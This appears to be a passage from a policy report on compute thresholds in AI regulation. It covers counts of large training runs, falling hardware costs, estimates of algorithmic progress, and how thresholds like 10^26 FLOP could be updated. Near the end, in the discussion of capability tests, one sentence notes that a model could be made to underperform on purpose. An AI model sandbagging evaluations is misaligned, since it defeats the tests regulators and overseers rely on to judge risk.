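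Inflection-2.5 is one borderline case. Its developer, Inflection AI, said it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Epoch AI included it on the list anyway because it performed better than the company's previous model, which had used 10^25 FLOP. The list also includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training at the time.

There is much less evidence about models above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's published estimates put at least three models over that threshold: Grok 3, Grok 4 and, less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, estimated at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP with a likely range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Epoch AI's median forecast was 10 models by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, and even its conservative scenario had about 10 by the start of 2027. The median scenario also had the first models above 10^27 FLOP appearing in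 2026, but no known training run has reached that level.

This shortfall probably reflects limited disclosure more than a small number of runs. At 40% of peak FP8 speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 16,000 H100s for 90 days, less than 1% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Several developers could therefore have trained many such models without publishing enough for anyone to estimate their training compute. But the turn to reinforcement learning after GPT-4.5 reduced the need for very large pretraining runs, so the true count could still be below the median forecast.

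Investment is easier to check, and it has kept up with the median scenario. Threefold annual growth from $3 billion in early 2025 gives a cluster worth $27 billion at the start of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion and that Colossus 2 cost a similar amount. These totals include buildings and power equipment, which the forecast leaves out, so the hardware alone may cost close to $27 billion. The conservative scenario's $30 billion in 2030 therefore already looks too low.

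### What the counts leave out

The forecasts count only models that meet Epoch AI's criteria for notability, but other models can also exceed a legal threshold, especially one far below the frontier. In 2025, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, the level that the European Commission uses as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. Only 84 of them were notable and had a specific compute estimate. Epoch AI warns that its projections could be four or more times too low for thresholds two to three orders of magnitude below the frontier. By 2030, 10^26 FLOP would be that far below the frontier, so the true count above that threshold could be much higher than the projected 235.

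Developers also release several versions of the same model. Epoch AI counts a pretraining run and everything built on it as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, count once. A law that counted each version separately would cover more models. The Commission's guidelines treat a modified model as new only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so ordinary fine-tuning by other companies would not add to the count.

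Epoch AI can count only publicly known models, so its count leaves out those that companies use only internally. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain how they decide whether to use a frontier model internally, so a regulator could have to deal with models that are not on any public list.

The number of developers matters as well as the number of models, because a company writes one safety framework for all its frontier models but has to assess each model separately. Only 12 organisations developed the 33 models in Epoch AI's list, and three of them, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, developed 19 of the models. Cheaper chips would help smaller companies train models above 10^26 FLOP, but under the FRONTIER Act such a company would not have to publish a framework or have a yearly audit until it had spent $1 billion on AI within three years.

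## How long a compute threshold keeps its meaning

A law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers only training runs above a certain cost, and lawmakers also use the threshold as a rough proxy for what a model can do. Over time, cheaper chips lower that cost, and better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same number of operations.

### The price of reaching a threshold

In the opening example, a dollar's worth of H100 use bought 1.7 × 10^18 operations, so a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $60 million in hardware. The time until the same run costs a tenth as much is:

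years = ln 10 / ln(yearly growth factor of price-performance)

| Growth in price-performance | Years until ten times cheaper | Cost after 5 years | Cost after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% a year | 5.8 | $8 million | $1.1 million |
| 37% a year | 7.3 | $12 million | $2.6 million |
| 16% a year | 15.5 | $29 million | $14 million |
| None | never | $60 million | $60 million |

These figures leave out electricity, which adds about $9.5 million at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

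Shorter number formats can lower the price faster. Moving from FP16 to FP8 on the same H100s halves the price to $30 million. If operations per dollar, with all formats counted equally, keep growing 74% a year, the price falls tenfold in 4.2 years, but that growth can continue only while formats keep getting shorter.

If hardware stops improving, a training run at the threshold costs the same each year, but the threshold still covers more developers because budgets grow. Suppose a developer can afford a tenth of the required compute and its budget grows 3.5-fold a year, the same rate as the cost of the largest training runs. It reaches the threshold in 1.8 years without any chip progress, and in 1.4 years if price-performance also grows 49% a year.

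### The ability behind the number

Algorithmic progress reduces, over time, the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, it falls tenfold in 2.1 years, whether or not chips improve. A developer could then use 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, to match a model that had needed 10^26 FLOP two years earlier.

The cost of a given ability falls faster still, because each operation also gets cheaper. Together, the two rates cut the cost by a factor of 3 × 1.49 ≈ 4.5 a year, so an ability becomes ten times cheaper in 1.5 years. If chips stop improving, this takes 2.1 years. After five years, matching a model that costs $60 million today would cost about $34,000 with chip progress. Without it, the cost would be about $250,000, which is seven times higher but still about 240 times lower than today.

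Some past training costs fell at a similar pace. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 cost, a fall by a factor of 3.2 each year.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

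Researchers disagree widely about the rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single ability score for each of 179 models. They assumed that:

score = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation used one training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This result depends heavily on k. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year, Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full uncertainty range is 1 to 50.

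The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the research institute MIRI. It uses only models that reached a given level of ability with less training compute than any earlier model. This suits questions about how quickly followers can catch up, but it leaves few models at each level. The rate may also include gains from copying larger models or from preparing models for the tests used to measure them.

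In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments and found a much lower rate. They trained small language models with and without particular improvements and extrapolated the compute savings to the scale of 2023. The total was a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 times a year. Two changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older design, with the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and they learned to divide compute better between parameters and data.

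Both changes save more compute at larger scales. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Some of what looks like steady progress from new algorithms may therefore come from running a few old ones at ever larger scale. However, this conclusion extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had only 29 million parameters.

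Other estimates lie between these or below them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a factor of about 3 a year from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a factor of 1.6 a year when model size and data stay fixed. In Epoch AI's February 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

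The next table shows how much a hardware stall matters at each rate.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until an ability is ten times cheaper, chips improving 49% a year | The same, chips stalled | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 2.7 | 4.9 | 27 months |
| 2.1× | 2.0 | 3.1 | 13 months |
| 3× | 1.5 | 2.1 | 7 months |
| 6× | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3 months |
| 10× | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2 months |
| 60× | 0.51 | 0.56 | under a month |

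Chip efficiency matters most if algorithms improve slowly. It may also affect algorithmic progress itself, because a stall in chip efficiency would slow the growth of training compute and, with it, any algorithmic gains that depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that past improvement in algorithms would have appeared much smaller if compute had not grown. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, recent models gain about 63% a year in efficiency over LSTMs while training compute grows roughly fourfold a year. If a chip stall cut compute growth to 2.75-fold a year, the same relation would give an efficiency gain of about 42% a year.

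Scale cannot explain all of the progress, though. Ho points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a test of general knowledge, which implies progress of 2 to 5 times a year at constant compute. Ho thinks better training data accounts for much of the rest, including recent gains in ability that came with little growth in training compute. Three times a year is a reasonable working figure for pretraining, but the true rate could easily be twice as high.

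### Who reaches an ability first

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training, adapting an argument about data from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model with any given ability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, gets more ability for the same money. Large developers therefore keep reaching new abilities first, while older abilities spread to everyone else.

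How long a smaller developer takes to match the leader's present ability depends on the gap in their budgets. A developer with 1% of the leader's budget can do so in 3.1 years if costs fall by a factor of 4.5 each year, and in 4.2 years if chips stop improving. This assumes that the smaller developer knows the same algorithms and that they work equally well at its scale. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that smaller developers gain less from algorithms, so the delay could be longer.

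The leader's advantage can also shrink when performance on a task has a ceiling, as it does for recognising handwritten digits. Extra compute then barely improves the leader's results, and others catch up. For abilities without a ceiling, Pilz and colleagues argue that governments should watch the largest developers most closely and use the time before dangerous abilities spread to prepare defences.

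That delay is often much shorter than training costs imply, because some developers publish their models' parameters, which lets others use the models without paying to train them. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. A hardware stall would do little to slow this spread, except by making the models more expensive to run.

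### The dispute over fixed thresholds

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the best-known critique of compute thresholds, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to track. Small models increasingly outperform large ones. Among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters on one public leaderboard, the best daily scores rose from an average of 39% to 77% in about two years. Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM 176B, which has 22 times as many parameters. These comparisons somewhat overstate the savings in compute, since developers often train small models on more text.

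Hooker also objects that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26. Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next piece of text, but they are much worse at predicting when a particular ability will appear. Hooker argues that a fixed limit works for blood alcohol because its relationship to impairment is stable. Training compute is very unevenly distributed across models, and the distribution shifts every year, so a threshold that suits one year's models is soon out of date.

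Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that compute is a crude measure of risk but reply that it should serve only as a first filter. A model above the threshold gets a closer evaluation, and the results determine which safeguards it needs. Compute suits the first step because a developer can calculate it before training starts and outsiders can check it. It also rises with the cost of training, so at first the threshold doesn't affect small developers.

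Later tests can clear harmless models that exceed the threshold, but dangerous models below it may never be tested. Algorithmic progress makes the threshold more likely to miss dangerous models every year. The Commission can partly address this by using its power to classify smaller models individually.

GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5 but used less training compute. Ho and colleagues give GPT-5 a score of 2.65 and GPT-4.5 a score of 2.09, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. A threshold set between their training compute totals would have covered only GPT-4.5.

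### Reinforcement learning, distillation and inference

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning then used around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest typical case they knew of. Reinforcement learning now uses a large part of the compute in some training runs, and a count of pretraining alone would miss it. The FRONTIER Act and the preamble to the EU AI Act both include later stages of training, and the preamble also counts the generation of synthetic data.

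Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, further weakens the link between compute and ability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold across a broad range of abilities. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the outputs of its larger R1, the smaller model scored 73% on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 80%. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 29%.

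Even a several-fold reduction in training compute can move a model below a threshold. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used 4 × 10^24 FLOP and, much more speculatively, that OpenAI's o1 used 4 × 10^25. R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks, yet the EU's threshold lies between the two estimates.

Models can also improve after training by doing more computation for each answer, for example by reasoning at length or trying a problem several times. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU AI Act, the withdrawn US executive order and Britain's emerging rules, and found that none of them attaches obligations to this inference compute. If the amount of inference a dollar of hardware buys grew 49% a year, it would be about seven times as large after five years, so users could get more out of a model whose training compute has not changed.

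*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. This measure would track ability better, but it would be harder to use as a first filter because inference compute varies between users and a developer cannot know it before releasing the model.

### Ways to update a threshold

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons, but it contains no formula or timetable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still lists the threshold at 10^25 FLOP in September 2026, so the number had not changed by then. The paper also reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically.

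Heim and Koessler think the reference to hardware efficiency may reflect a misunderstanding. Better chips let more developers afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, but they do not change what that model can do or how dangerous it is. Raising the threshold for this reason would reduce the burden on companies and regulators, but it would also exempt models that are just as risky as before.

Regulators therefore have to decide whether a threshold should keep pace with the largest training runs or keep covering the same level of ability. The US executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023, about five times the training compute of GPT-4. Keeping it at five times the largest known run, Grok 4, would now mean raising it to about 2.5 × 10^27. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, a threshold that still covered the same level of ability would be about 3 ×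 10^24, roughly 800 times lower than the one based on Grok 4.

| What the rule does | If price-performance grows 49% a year | If price-performance stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the number to keep its price constant | Tenfold rise every 5.8 years | No change needed |
| Lowers the number to keep its ability constant | Tenfold cut every 2.1 years | The same, or slower if algorithms slow too |
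| Ties the number to the largest run | About a fivefold rise each year | About a 3.5-fold rise each year |
| Sets a training cost in dollars | The compute it allows grows 49% a year | The compute it allows stays constant |
| Tests what models can do | More developers have models to test | The number still grows, but more slowly |

Lowering the threshold over time keeps it tied to what models can do, but it also covers more and more developers. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. One H100 running at 40% of its peak for a year performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/8,000 of 10^26. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, it would close that gap in about eight years even if chips never improved. At a factor of 1.6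 a year, it would take about 19 years. Both estimates assume that algorithmic progress keeps saving as much at small scales as at large ones, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt.

Tying the threshold to the largest run keeps the number of covered models fairly steady. Hooker similarly proposes scrutinizing the top 5–10% of each year's models, ranked by a mix of measures that includes compute. If developers released 162 notable models in a year, as in Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030, her proposal would cover 8 to 16 of them.

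Such a rule also stops covering abilities that were recently new. Suppose it covers models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run, and the largest run grows fivefold a year. A run that matches today's largest would then stop being covered after 17 months. By that time, matching today's best model would cost about an eighth as much, so the rule would exempt new models of that ability just as more developers could afford them. If chips stop improving, the exemption would come after 22 months, with a similar fall in cost.

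Capability tests avoid much of this drift because they measure ability directly. But Heim and Koessler note that evaluators can run these tests only once a model exists, that the results change with the wording of the questions, and that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability. A company could also make a model underperform on purpose. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using tests after a compute threshold, not in place of one.

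Tests of company size, like those in the FRONTIER Act, spare small developers the heaviest duties. But a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's, and a fixed amount of spending buys a more capable model each year. Even if chips stop improving, algorithmic progress alone still adds as much ability each year as tripling the compute would.

Combining a compute threshold that follows the largest training runs with capability tests for models below it is more robust than using any single number. The threshold would catch new abilities, and the tests could catch older ones that remain dangerous. Neither would depend on chips improving at a particular rate, although cheaper chips would increase the number of models that need testing.

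### Rules based on chip performance

Some rules apply to hardware instead of models, so they depend more directly on chip progress. Ansari describes how the US export controls of 2022 and 2023 used performance thresholds to restrict which chips companies could sell to China. A fixed limit that once covered only the most advanced processors will eventually cover ordinary ones if chips keep improving, but will keep roughly the same meaning if progress stops. Algorithmic progress changes what buyers can train on chips below the limit, but not which chips the limit covers.

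The 2023 executive order also included a reporting rule for computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. In FP16, reaching that level takes about 100,000 H100s or about 25,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. In FP4, it takes fewer than 3,000 Rubin chips.
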